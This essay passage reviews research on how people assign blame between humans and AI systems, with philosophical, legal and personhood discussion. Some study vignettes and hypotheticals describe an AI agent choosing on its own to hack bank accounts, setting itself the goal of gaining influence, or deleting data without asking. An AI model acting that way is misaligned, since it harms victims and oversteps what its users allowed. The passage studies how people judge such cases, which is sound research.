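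Participants also could not use the sliders to assign points to the bank or to the company that built the AI, and the AI received between 35 and 52 out of 100. In Joo's first study, where a programmer, a company and a government were on the list, the AI received 8. The stories differ in other ways, but an AI probably looks more responsible when the only alternative is one employee.

### Autonomy or mind?

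Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People may assume that an AI at work follows instructions and stays within limits, while the human working with it can question it, override it and take charge, which would make the human seem to have had the real choice.

In the second study, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the partners. They gave the employee about 71 points with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. The AI partner raised the employee's responsibility by about 12 points. Perceived autonomy could explain about 5 of these points, but something else must account for the other 7.

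The third study did not support fear of replacement as an explanation for the rest. An employee who feels threatened by AI might own up to mistakes to seem valuable, but people with an AI partner did not feel their self-worth more threatened than people with a human partner did, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

The fourth study tested mind perception by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI averaged 3.6, and the human colleague 4.6 or 5.0, depending on whether participants imagined themselves or Jo in the team. But after controlling for whether the partner was an AI, these ratings did not predict how responsible participants judged the employee to be. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that an AI's freedom to act is what matters at work, whatever its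 mental abilities.

The comparison is slightly biased against mind perception. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, splitting 100 points between two partners, but they rated mind on a different scale and for one partner only. Answers on similar scales tend to correlate even when the underlying judgments are not closely linked. The two tests also came from different studies. Because these studies did not vary how much autonomy the AI had, this analysis, like Hidalgo and colleagues' models, cannot establish which judgment people made first.

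Joo found that seeing a mind in an AI increased the blame it received. The study compared people who all judged AI systems but saw different amounts of mind in them, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues analysed human and AI partners together. Both findings may hold, because seeing a mind in an AI may make some difference to how much people blame it without explaining why they blame a human beside it more.

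### Managers who take an algorithm's advice

Researchers at Poznań University of Economics and Business found the same pattern among people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three experiments with more than 400 managers, published in the *Journal of Business Research* and described by the university in *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?* The managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. Some received a recommendation from an algorithm, and others received the same one from the human-resources department.

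Managers advised by an algorithm took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethical norms than managers advised by human resources. When the decision was morally neutral, the source of the advice made no difference. The university suggests that a manager can tell himself that human-resources specialists must have had their reasons, but cannot share guilt with an algorithm.

The idea about specialists may explain the result on its own. A human-resources department is supposed to know the rules on personal data, so its recommendation is some evidence that using the data is allowed. An algorithm that predicts good hires offers no such assurance. A manager could therefore feel more responsible after the algorithm's advice because nobody had checked whether using the data was acceptable. We could test this by having the algorithm report that it had checked the rules, or by having the advice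 come from a colleague with no expertise in them.

A related study by Gaczek and Leszczyński in the *Journal of Business Ethics* found the same pattern in other people's judgments. The university's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* reports that managers who relied directly on an AI's marketing recommendations were blamed more for bad outcomes than managers who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also felt more responsible and became less willing to make ethically doubtful decisions. The university calls this a "bright side" of AI but is unsure whether the effect will last once AI advice is ordinary. Neither of its accounts gives effect sizes, so we cannot tell whether the effects are large enough to change what many managers do.

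*Beyond Efficiency*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, is less optimistic. It warns that ethical accountability can weaken when it is unclear who is responsible for decisions informed by AI, and recommends that organisations state who is. The two views are compatible if the managers in the Polish experiments felt responsible because the final decision was obviously theirs.

Employees lower in an organization may be held responsible for decisions they did not make. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. The employees had to explain and defend AI decisions that they often did not fully understand. They rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. This could help customers, but an employee who rewords a decision also looks more like the person who made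 it.

### Equal partners and responsible tools

Some experiments find that deciding with a machine changes how responsible people feel, but one by Kirchkamp and Strobel, described by Feier and colleagues, did not. It used a dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with somebody who has no say. Players who shared the decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as players who shared it with a person. They also made slightly fewer selfish choices, but that difference could have been due to chance.

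A result like this may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, or it may reflect a real difference between the situations. A player in a dictator game knows what they chose and that taking more leaves less for someone else, whereas the bank employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' stories knows only that the team made a mistake. People may rely on assumptions about machines mainly when they don't know who did what. This would also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that the difference in responsibility between humans and machines was smaller in laboratory interactions than in imagined ones.

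Other results are hard to explain by autonomy alone. Longin and colleagues studied how people judge a driver who uses an AI-powered assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants said that the AI assistant was only a tool, yet held it partly responsible for both successes and failures, according to a Neuroscience News summary, *Who's to Blame? How We Perceive Responsibility in Human-AI Collaborations*. They did not treat the ordinary instrument this way. If responsibility depended only on freedom to choose, participants should have assigned none to something they considered a tool.

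Even people who say AI is only a tool seem to take the label "AI" to mean something that could have done better. Participants may have meant only that the assistant helped to cause the outcome, but an ordinary navigation instrument can do that too, by giving bad directions.

### Who chose to hack the bank?

Most of these studies compare an AI partner with a human one but are vague about how much freedom the AI has. Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied that freedom in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their stories, a user gives an AI system an instruction, the AI hacks into bank accounts, and customers lose money. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not force them to blame the other less.

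About 160 people were each given one of three versions of a scenario. In one, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In the most extreme, the AI also sets the goal of making money, because it works out that money would increase its influence in society.

The researchers then swapped the roles in an experiment with another 160 people. An AI gave the instruction and a human carried out the hacking, either because the AI ordered it or on the human's own initiative after the AI had asked for money. The table gives the average blame in all five versions.

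| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | about 25 |

Participants blamed the user most when the user had ordered the crime, although the AI committed it. When the AI chose the means, they blamed the AI more than they blamed the user. Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern. The AI's rating rose from 62 to 80 when it chose the means, and the user's fell from 82 to 51.

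Participants always blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. The difference was about 20 points for choosing to hack, 25 for making a harmless request that led to hacking, 30 for ordering the hacking, and 40 for hacking on somebody else's orders. So blame depended on being human as well as on choosing the means. These comparisons combine two experiments, and the participants who read the stories with the roles swapped were about seven years older on average, so the exact differences are less certain than the general pattern.

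Carro and Lagnado compare their result with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one person instigated a harm and another carried it out. Participants in the earlier experiment generally saw the person who carried out the harm as the actual cause. When an AI carried it out, participants instead saw the person who gave the order as the cause. An order to hack may excuse an AI more than a person because people expect the AI to obey, so it seems to have had little choice, whereas a person could have refused.

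Participants' explanations of their ratings partly support this. In an initial experiment with 50 people, in which the AI chose to hack, 20% of the explanations mentioned autonomy, another 26% intention or foresight, and 18% the breaking of a norm. Some participants considered autonomy, but some also considered other things that go with choosing to commit a crime.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one scenario, the AI only followed the user's orders, and the developer had released it to beat competitors despite knowing from tests that it could attack banks. Participants gave this developer 78 points of blame. In the other scenario, the AI chose the means itself, and the developer had skipped the tests. Adding the developer to this scenario clearly lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People seem to judge the human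 parties relative to one another and the machine separately.

In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, the two parts received 70 and 79 points of blame and the user received 28. The user received 50 for the same actions when the AI was described as a single system. A firm might therefore lower the blame on its own staff just by describing its software as a chain of components. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI did not lower the user's blame, which was 93 points.

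### Delegation, autonomy and point of view

Much of this fits the idea that people blame whoever they think freely chose the step that did the harm, and assume it was the human when they don't know who chose. Delegating could then move the blame to a machine, but only if the instruction let the machine decide how to carry it out. This would explain why the bank employees in Nyilasy and colleagues' study were given extra responsibility, while the users in Carro and Lagnado's study sometimes escaped responsibility.

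The rule also makes testable predictions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority, and Carro and Lagnado's stories come close to testing this. When the AI chose the means, it received 74 points of blame and the user received 50, which supports the rule.

However, blame does not shift steadily from the user to the AI as the AI gains autonomy. The ratings were nearly the same whether the AI chose its own goal or only the means, even though choosing the goal gives it much more autonomy. Choosing the harmful step seems to matter, and further freedom seems to add little, at least in a story where that step is already a serious crime.

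The rule also needs an addition for people who follow orders. Hacking on orders instead of by choice cut the AI's blame from 74 to 47, but the human's only from 94 to 87. The human did not choose the plan but could have refused. Blame seems to depend both on choosing the plan and on being able to refuse it, and people assume that humans can refuse and machines mostly can't. The manager in the Polish experiments likewise did not propose using the candidates' personal information but could have said no.

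A human delegate has more freedom than an algorithm, so delegating to a human should have protected people from blame more, but in Feier and colleagues' experiment only delegating to an algorithm seemed to help. Nobody in that experiment chose to do harm, and people may judge honest errors differently from wrongdoing. But Nyilasy and colleagues found that blame shifted toward the human almost as much for a filing error as for falsified finances. A better explanation may be that Feier and colleagues' experiment did not show a real difference between the two kinds of delegate.

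In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, people gave themselves about nine points less responsibility than they gave Jo, whether the partner was human or an AI. Having an AI partner instead of a human one raised the employee's share by about the same amount from both points of view: ten points when people judged themselves and nine when they judged Jo.

Joo cites a study in which people who decided jointly with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes but left responsibility for bad ones to the AI. This need not contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, because people can blame an AI for a failure and still blame it less than they would have blamed a colleague. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, participants left slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI but still took more than they did with a human partner. None of the participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies were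 the customers who had lost out, whereas the judges in Feier and colleagues' experiment had real money at stake. This may be one reason why the results differ.

In the warehouse example, the rule predicts that blame would not always go to the people with the most power. Suppose the director told an AI agent only to cut wage costs by a tenth, and it chose to dismiss people who had been ill. Like the user who asked for money, the director would avoid much of the blame, which would go to the agent. The director might be blamed even less if the firm mentioned the software company and described the agent as several connected tools.

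If Lund had checked the software's list, he would be much easier to blame, since he could have crossed out Pruitt's name. Colleagues who knew only that Lund and the software had drawn up the list together would probably assume that he was in control, but he may have had only one hour to check a hundred scores. Perceived autonomy could produce Elish's moral crumple zone in this way, because people respond to the control a human seems to have, which may be much greater than the control the job allows. None of these experiments varied how much time the human had to check, so we do not know whether Lund's colleagues would blame him less if they learned he had only an hour.

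## Who answers when the algorithm cannot, and does punishing it satisfy anyone?

Suppose everyone involved in Pruitt's dismissal has a good excuse. The clerk made the kind of slip everyone makes occasionally, and Lund had one hour to check a hundred scores. The director relied on software with a good record, and the company that sold it had tested it carefully. If the algorithm cannot be morally responsible, as Johnson, Véliz and Keshet hold, Pruitt cannot fairly blame anyone. Philosophers have argued about such cases for two decades, and courts have to settle them regardless.

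### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the familiar idea that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

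Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker did not write the rule that caused the delay, and nobody in the building chose it. The argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
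2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it then does.
4. We will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

The third step does not follow as easily as it seems to. The maker cannot predict that the elevator will strand this executive on this day, but Matthias stresses that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. The maker therefore knows that somebody will wait too long, and can decide how long a wait to allow before a simpler program takes over. Matthias replies that knowing how often a machine fails is no guarantee against a particular failure. That is true, but we also hold people responsible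 for the risks they impose, as we do with a drunk driver who doesn't know whom he will hit.

The argument also covers fewer algorithms than people often think. The warehouse's points formula doesn't learn and anyone can read it, so its errors don't create the responsibility gap Matthias describes. The AI agent that the director told only to cut wage costs comes much closer to creating one.

### The retribution gap

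Compensation is the easier half of the problem, according to Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Liability without fault or an insurance fund can provide it. Retribution is different, because it means punishing someone who deserves it. On the standard account that Danaher adopts, people deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. This leads to a second argument:

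1. When an agent causes harm, people want to punish that agent or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or their makers and programmers.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. So there will be a retribution gap, in which people look for a culprit and no suitable one exists.

Danaher supports the first premise with experiments in which people gave up something of their own to punish those who broke a group's norms. Their punishments depended more on how blameworthy the offender was than on how well the punishment would deter others. For the fourth premise, he argues that robots lack the mental states that culpability requires, and that makers neither intend nor expect what a learning machine comes to do. Large teams also build these machines, so any blame that reaches the makers is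 divided among many people.

Someone who believes in retribution could answer that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but worries that people who still want retribution may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that keep finding nobody guilty.

Danaher also considers whether people could satisfy their wish for retribution by punishing the machine. In an episode of the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch and seems to feel he has dealt with it. Danaher thinks we would only be tricking ourselves, and that companies would have a reason to build machines that attract blame. He has more sympathy for treating a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops. If everybody knew the rule in advance, managers could hardly complain of unfairness, and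 they would have a reason to build in an off switch. But he warns that such a rule can still clash with people's intuitions.

### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard thinks the debate about responsibility gaps is confused. Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace the harm to a person who is responsible, there is no gap. If we can't, and it isn't fitting to hold the machine responsible either, then no one should be held responsible, so there is still no gap.

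Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise hold that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the key question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable, and that seems the right question to ask about the warehouse. If one wrongful dismissal in a thousand is too many, the firm was already wrong to use the software before the clerk forgot to mark Pruitt's sick leave.

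*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system built to optimise something can bear no responsibility, so introducing one concentrates responsibility in its designers, deployers and operators. This does not follow, since a hurricane bears no responsibility either, and that does not make the weather forecaster guilty. The paper still has to show what each person did wrong, and it tries to do so by assigning each of them a duty, such as the operator's duty to verify what the system produces.

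Peter Königs takes a middle position, that responsibility gaps exist but need not trouble us. Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The objection is mostly about words. If "gap" implies that something is missing that ought to be there, Königs should say instead that some harms have no culprit, which he can do without changing his view.

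These replies do little to answer Danaher, because his retribution gap depends on people wanting someone to punish. Tigard may persuade Pruitt that she has nobody to blame and still leave her as angry as before.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, a great many people are usually responsible. The argument depends on a sense of "responsible" that does not require fault. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care but still runs over a child. We don't blame the driver, but we would think it callous if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and what happened was beyond his control.

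Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused or helped to cause a harm and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Shoemaker would deny that the driver is answerable, since the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. In defence of his view, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason persists when we fail to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people survives the accident as an obligation to do the next best thing, which includes giving the parents an answer.

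On this account, Pruitt can ask many people for an answer. The clerk, Lund, the director, the engineers who decided that absence should lower a score and the testers who approved it all contributed, and all plausibly had some duty to guard against unfair dismissals. Each of them owes her no less because the others are also responsible. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is a fixed quantity, with each person's share shrinking as more people become responsible. Experiments that make participants divide 100 points among the parties are designed as if it were fixed.

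In practice, Pruitt cannot question everybody who worked on the software, and picking one of them would be arbitrary. Kiener's solution draws on David Enoch's idea that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether such a declaration could close a gap. Critics objected that saying "I make myself responsible" cannot create responsibility. But if the director is already answerable, the declaration only has to make it fair for Pruitt to bring her hospital letter to the director's office.

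This works best where the obligations are clear. Someone who wrote a small piece of free software that ended up inside the product may have contributed to the dismissal, but they probably had no duty toward warehouse workers. Kiener also claims that once people reliably answer for what their machines do, we may not need blame unless their answers reveal a fault. If Danaher is right about human nature, that will not be enough for many victims. Whether it is enough depends partly on what people want when a machine has harmed somebody, and researchers have begun to ask them.

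### Wanting to punish a machine

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and either had a supervisor or acted alone. On a four-point scale (probably 0 to 3, judging by the averages), participants rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48, against 2.34 for humans, and the punishment they deserved at 1.42, against 2.41. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54, against 1.92 for humans.

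The researchers also asked what punishing a machine would achieve and whether people would allow the conditions punishment requires. A court cannot make a machine pay compensation unless the machine owns something, and it is hard to imagine imprisoning one that has no physical independence. Here the scale had five points with a neutral middle, so a negative average means people mostly disagreed.

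| Statement about AI programs and robots | Average |
|---|---|
| They should be able to hold assets | −0.96 |
| They should have physical independence | −0.55 |
| Punishing them would give them what they deserve | −0.89 |
| Punishing them would deter them from future offences | −0.75 |
| They could learn from their wrongful actions | 0.55 |

Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they believe it would not work and refuse to make it possible. People who thought punishment would deter or give the machine what it deserved wanted more of it (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28). People also expected machines to learn, but those who expected this were no keener on punishment than others (−0.02). This suggests that the conflict can't be explained by people using "punish" to mean "retrain".

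The ratings of how much to punish machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, more than the 1.12 that an even spread over the four answers would give, so many participants must have chosen the ends of the scale. Some of the conflict is therefore between people who disagree with each other. Still, Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine whether or not they saw a point in it.

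*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested Danaher's idea more directly, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. It adapted a case that Robert Sparrow had used to argue that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible for their crimes. In its version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the others it was an AI system called EMEX2.

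People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Its average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. People held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the average hardly differed between the two versions.

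So people do not seem to assign less responsibility when a machine commits the crime. Some of it shifts to the human in charge, much as it shifted to the bank employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse the human higher up when a machine is involved, but their participants' ratings of the general show the reverse. Kneer and Christen see the results as evidence for a retribution gap, although they had participants rate responsibility and did not ask whether they wanted the general or the machine punished.

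*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes a possible "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to harm by an AI fails to meet the public's expectations, and sets aside the question of who deserves punishment. The gap could arise if a court punished nobody, punished the developer in the AI's place, or punished the AI in a way that seemed empty. The paper cites the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to feel satisfied when somebody other than the apparent culprit suffers.

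An experiment by Ferdig and Mishra fits badly with the doubts people expressed to Lima and colleagues. The researchers had a computer program cheat participants out of a fair share of a reward. Some participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. People may punish a program on impulse even if they would decide against it after thinking it over.

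Proposals for punishing AI mostly adapt human penalties. Gabriel Hallevy suggests deletion in place of execution and work for the public good in place of community service. Ungless and colleagues doubt that people would recognise these as punishments, since deleting a program may not seem to harm it. Their paper proposes research but reports no results, and the satisfaction gap remains a hypothesis. No study described here compares how people actually wronged by an algorithm respond when a court deletes the software, fines its maker or corrects the mistake. Pruitt would probably rather have her job than see the software deleted.

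### Where the machine's share goes

Jurors in court cannot punish an AI or find it at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on what happens to the blame they would have given it. In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system that deletes a business's data or a chatbot that leaks an unpublished manuscript. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

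Of the 190 participants who passed a check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Blaming the AI was only weakly related to how much planning or feeling people saw in the AI systems they used, and the relation could have been due to chance. People blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the deploying company had contributed to the harm (about 40% and 37% of judgments) than in the two where it had not (16% and 10%). This suggests that people often blame an AI when they also suspect the company behind it.

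Yet the AI's blame did not always pass to the company. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had faulted the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user. One participant took the opposite view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

The 73% figure assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share of the fault, so someone who scales up the other three shares proportionally to total 100 is also counted as moving blame to the victim. Compared with proportional scaling, the victim or the user received extra fault in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Even this may be somewhat high, since people rarely give exactly the same numbers twice and no group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list.

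In a hypothetical case, a baker's bookkeeper uses an AI agent to pay bills. The agent pays a forged invoice, and the baker loses $100,000. A juror assigns 10% of the fault to the baker, who ignored a warning from the bank, 40% to the company that deployed the agent, 20% to the bookkeeper and 30% to the agent. Under comparative negligence, the common American rule that reduces victims' compensation by their share of fault, the outcome depends on who, if anyone, bears the agent's 30%.

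| The agent's 30% goes | Baker's fault | Company's fault | Bookkeeper's fault | Baker recovers | Baker recovers if the bookkeeper cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | 10% | 70% | 20% | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| To all three in proportion | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | about $85,700 | about $57,100 |
| To all three equally | 20% | 50% | 30% | $80,000 | $50,000 |

We rescale in proportion by dividing each share by the remaining 70%, so the baker's 10% becomes 10/70, or 14.3%. The last column assumes that each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the baker could collect the full $90,000 or $85,700 from the company, which would have to recover the bookkeeper's share itself.

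Rescaling matters more in American states that give nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. If the juror had put 40% of the fault on the baker and 30% on the agent, rescaling would raise the baker's share to 57% and the compensation would fall from $60,000 to nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They worried that jurors might then invent a little fault for a rich company to make sure the victim got paid, so in a last round they explained such rules and showed the payments on a live calculator. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without a threshold. But the proposal would not help victims who are themselves assigned the AI's blame, and in 23 of the 97 judgments the victim alone received it.

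Another approach is to treat the AI like an employee. American law generally adds an employee's fault to the employer's, so if a warehouse employee carelessly costs someone money on the job, the firm bears his share of the liability. Without a similar rule for software, the firm could reduce what it owes by replacing him with a program.

### How the law answers now

In law, the organisation behind an algorithm usually answers for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case in which an Air Canada chatbot had wrongly told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held Air Canada as responsible for what its chatbot told customers as for the rest of its website. Ungless and colleagues cite the airline's defence as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which an organisation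 uses an algorithm to distance itself from its own acts.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts must divide fault between the system's developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. If Pruitt worked in Colorado and could show that the formula discriminated against people with an illness, the software company and the warehouse firm might each owe her something, and neither could assign a share of the fault to the formula.

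For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe compensation even without having been careless. The directive would not help Pruitt much, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not lost wages on their own.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 intervenes before anybody has lost a job. It protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. This guarantees that somebody can answer, in Kiener's sense, but not that the person had the time or authority to decide differently. A platform could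 technically comply by having a supervisor approve a hundred dismissals an hour, which would make that supervisor a moral crumple zone.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

Legislators could instead make the AI itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Legal personhood in this sense does not require a mind, since companies have it. The law can also grant some of its rights and duties without the others, so an AI might owe compensation without being open to criminal charges.

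*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima et al., 2020) sets out the arguments for and against personhood for AI systems. Supporters say it would make it simpler to compensate victims, who would no longer have to work out which of many people was at fault. It would also fit a legal system that already treats companies as persons, and it might give AI systems a motive to behave well. Opponents, including AI experts who signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, reply that the people behind an AI could use its personhood to avoid liability. They add that a robot may have "a body to kick, but no soul to damn", a phrase the paper quotes, since it cannot suffer a punishment and has nothing to pay victims with.

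In the baker's case, if the agent were a legal person with no money and each party paid only for its own share, the baker would collect 40% from the company and 20% from the bookkeeper, or $60,000 in all. The shield would save the company $30,000 that it would owe the baker if it had to answer for its agent. The law could require the company to give the agent funds or insurance, but it could just as well require the company to insure itself, and then the baker would gain nothing from the agent's personhood. Most of Lima and colleagues' participants would also refuse to let the agent hold money.

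Criminal law raises a harder obstacle. *'Hard AI Crime'* argues that an advanced AI agent could plausibly meet two requirements of a crime, the act and the intention, but that culpability is the problem. Many theories of punishment allow a court to punish offenders only as far as they are to blame, so the question is again whether an algorithm can be morally responsible at all. The example of companies also suggests that punishing an algorithm might not satisfy people. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis people were not content to see banks fined and wanted individual bankers punished.

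Lawyers currently tend to oppose making AI a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood, and notes that European documents since 2017 have warned against treating AI as human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that for now none should.

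The case for AI personhood may be strongest when the AI has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that keeps working after its owner is gone. If it then ruined someone, a court would have no deployer to take on the system's share of the fault. An insurance fund might pay the victim without any change in the system's legal status, but only if someone had paid into it before the owner was gone.

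## What would solidarity with an algorithm require?

A legislature could make an AI agent a legal person that owes people money, but nobody would have to care what happened to it. Solidarity requires more than caring, and philosophers disagree about how much more.

Suppose the warehouse firm is embarrassed by the mistake about Pruitt. In one version, it dismisses Lund, who drew up the list from the records he was given. In the other, it deletes the AI agent, which used the same records. In both, a packer on the night shift thinks this is unfair because a clerk made the original error, and offers a day's pay to help keep Lund or the agent. Most people would call the offer to help Lund solidarity. The offer to help the agent sounds like a mistake or a joke, but it is not obvious what is wrong with it, and the main theories of solidarity imply different answers.

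### Acting together and sharing a fate

Sangiovanni (2023) argues in *Solidarity* that solidarity is a kind of joint action, not a feeling. Strikers can remain in solidarity even as their anger gives way to boredom. On his account, solidarity begins with identification, in which people share a job, cause, way of life or experience that each considers important to who they are. They act in solidarity on that basis if they meet four conditions.

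1. Each intends to do their part in overcoming some serious adversity by pursuing a nearer goal together.
2. Each is committed to both aims, and to not coercing or deceiving the others along the way.
3. Each is committed to sharing the others' fate in whatever bears on the struggle.
4. They trust one another to do all this.

Sangiovanni illustrates the third condition with a runner in the London marathon who gave up his own chance of a good time to help an exhausted runner over the line. Help from a spectator would have been aid rather than solidarity, because a spectator has no finishing time to give up.

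The pay cut at the warehouse meets all four conditions. If everyone earns the same, a hundred people on 90% pay cost as much as ninety on full pay. So the ten people on the list have to take the cut too, and each of the hundred depends on the others to accept it.

Solidarity of this kind is mutual. The day's pay the packer gives up is solidarity if Lund fights his dismissal alongside the staff and would do the same for them, but it is closer to charity if he has gone home and stopped fighting. His rank is no obstacle, since Sangiovanni thinks people who act in solidarity disregard differences of status and keep a hierarchy only where it helps them reach their goal.

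The agent could help with such a campaign, for example by drafting an appeal and counting pledges. But Sangiovanni understands commitment as a lasting readiness, endorsed on reflection, to put narrow self-interest aside. The agent has no evident self-interest to put aside, and the director could reverse its instructions overnight. If the campaign fails, the staff lose money and the firm deletes the agent, but this is a shared fate only if deletion is a loss to the agent. The fourth condition, trust, is also a problem, because Sangiovanni distinguishes it from reliance. A thief may rely on an old man to leave his house at six every day, but cannot feel betrayed if the man stays in. Staff who relied on the agent's count would be annoyed if it turned out wrong, but could feel betrayed only if they took the agent to have a will, which returns to the dispute about resentment.

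The four conditions don't mention human beings. Sangiovanni even discusses solidarity among the member states of the European Union, though a state can presumably share another's fate only through its people. Identification is harder for a machine, because he says it involves empathy and sympathy for the others' situation. A system that could feel nothing would therefore never meet the conditions, however loyally it behaved, but one with feelings, something to lose and commitments of its own might.

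### Taking the side of the worst treated

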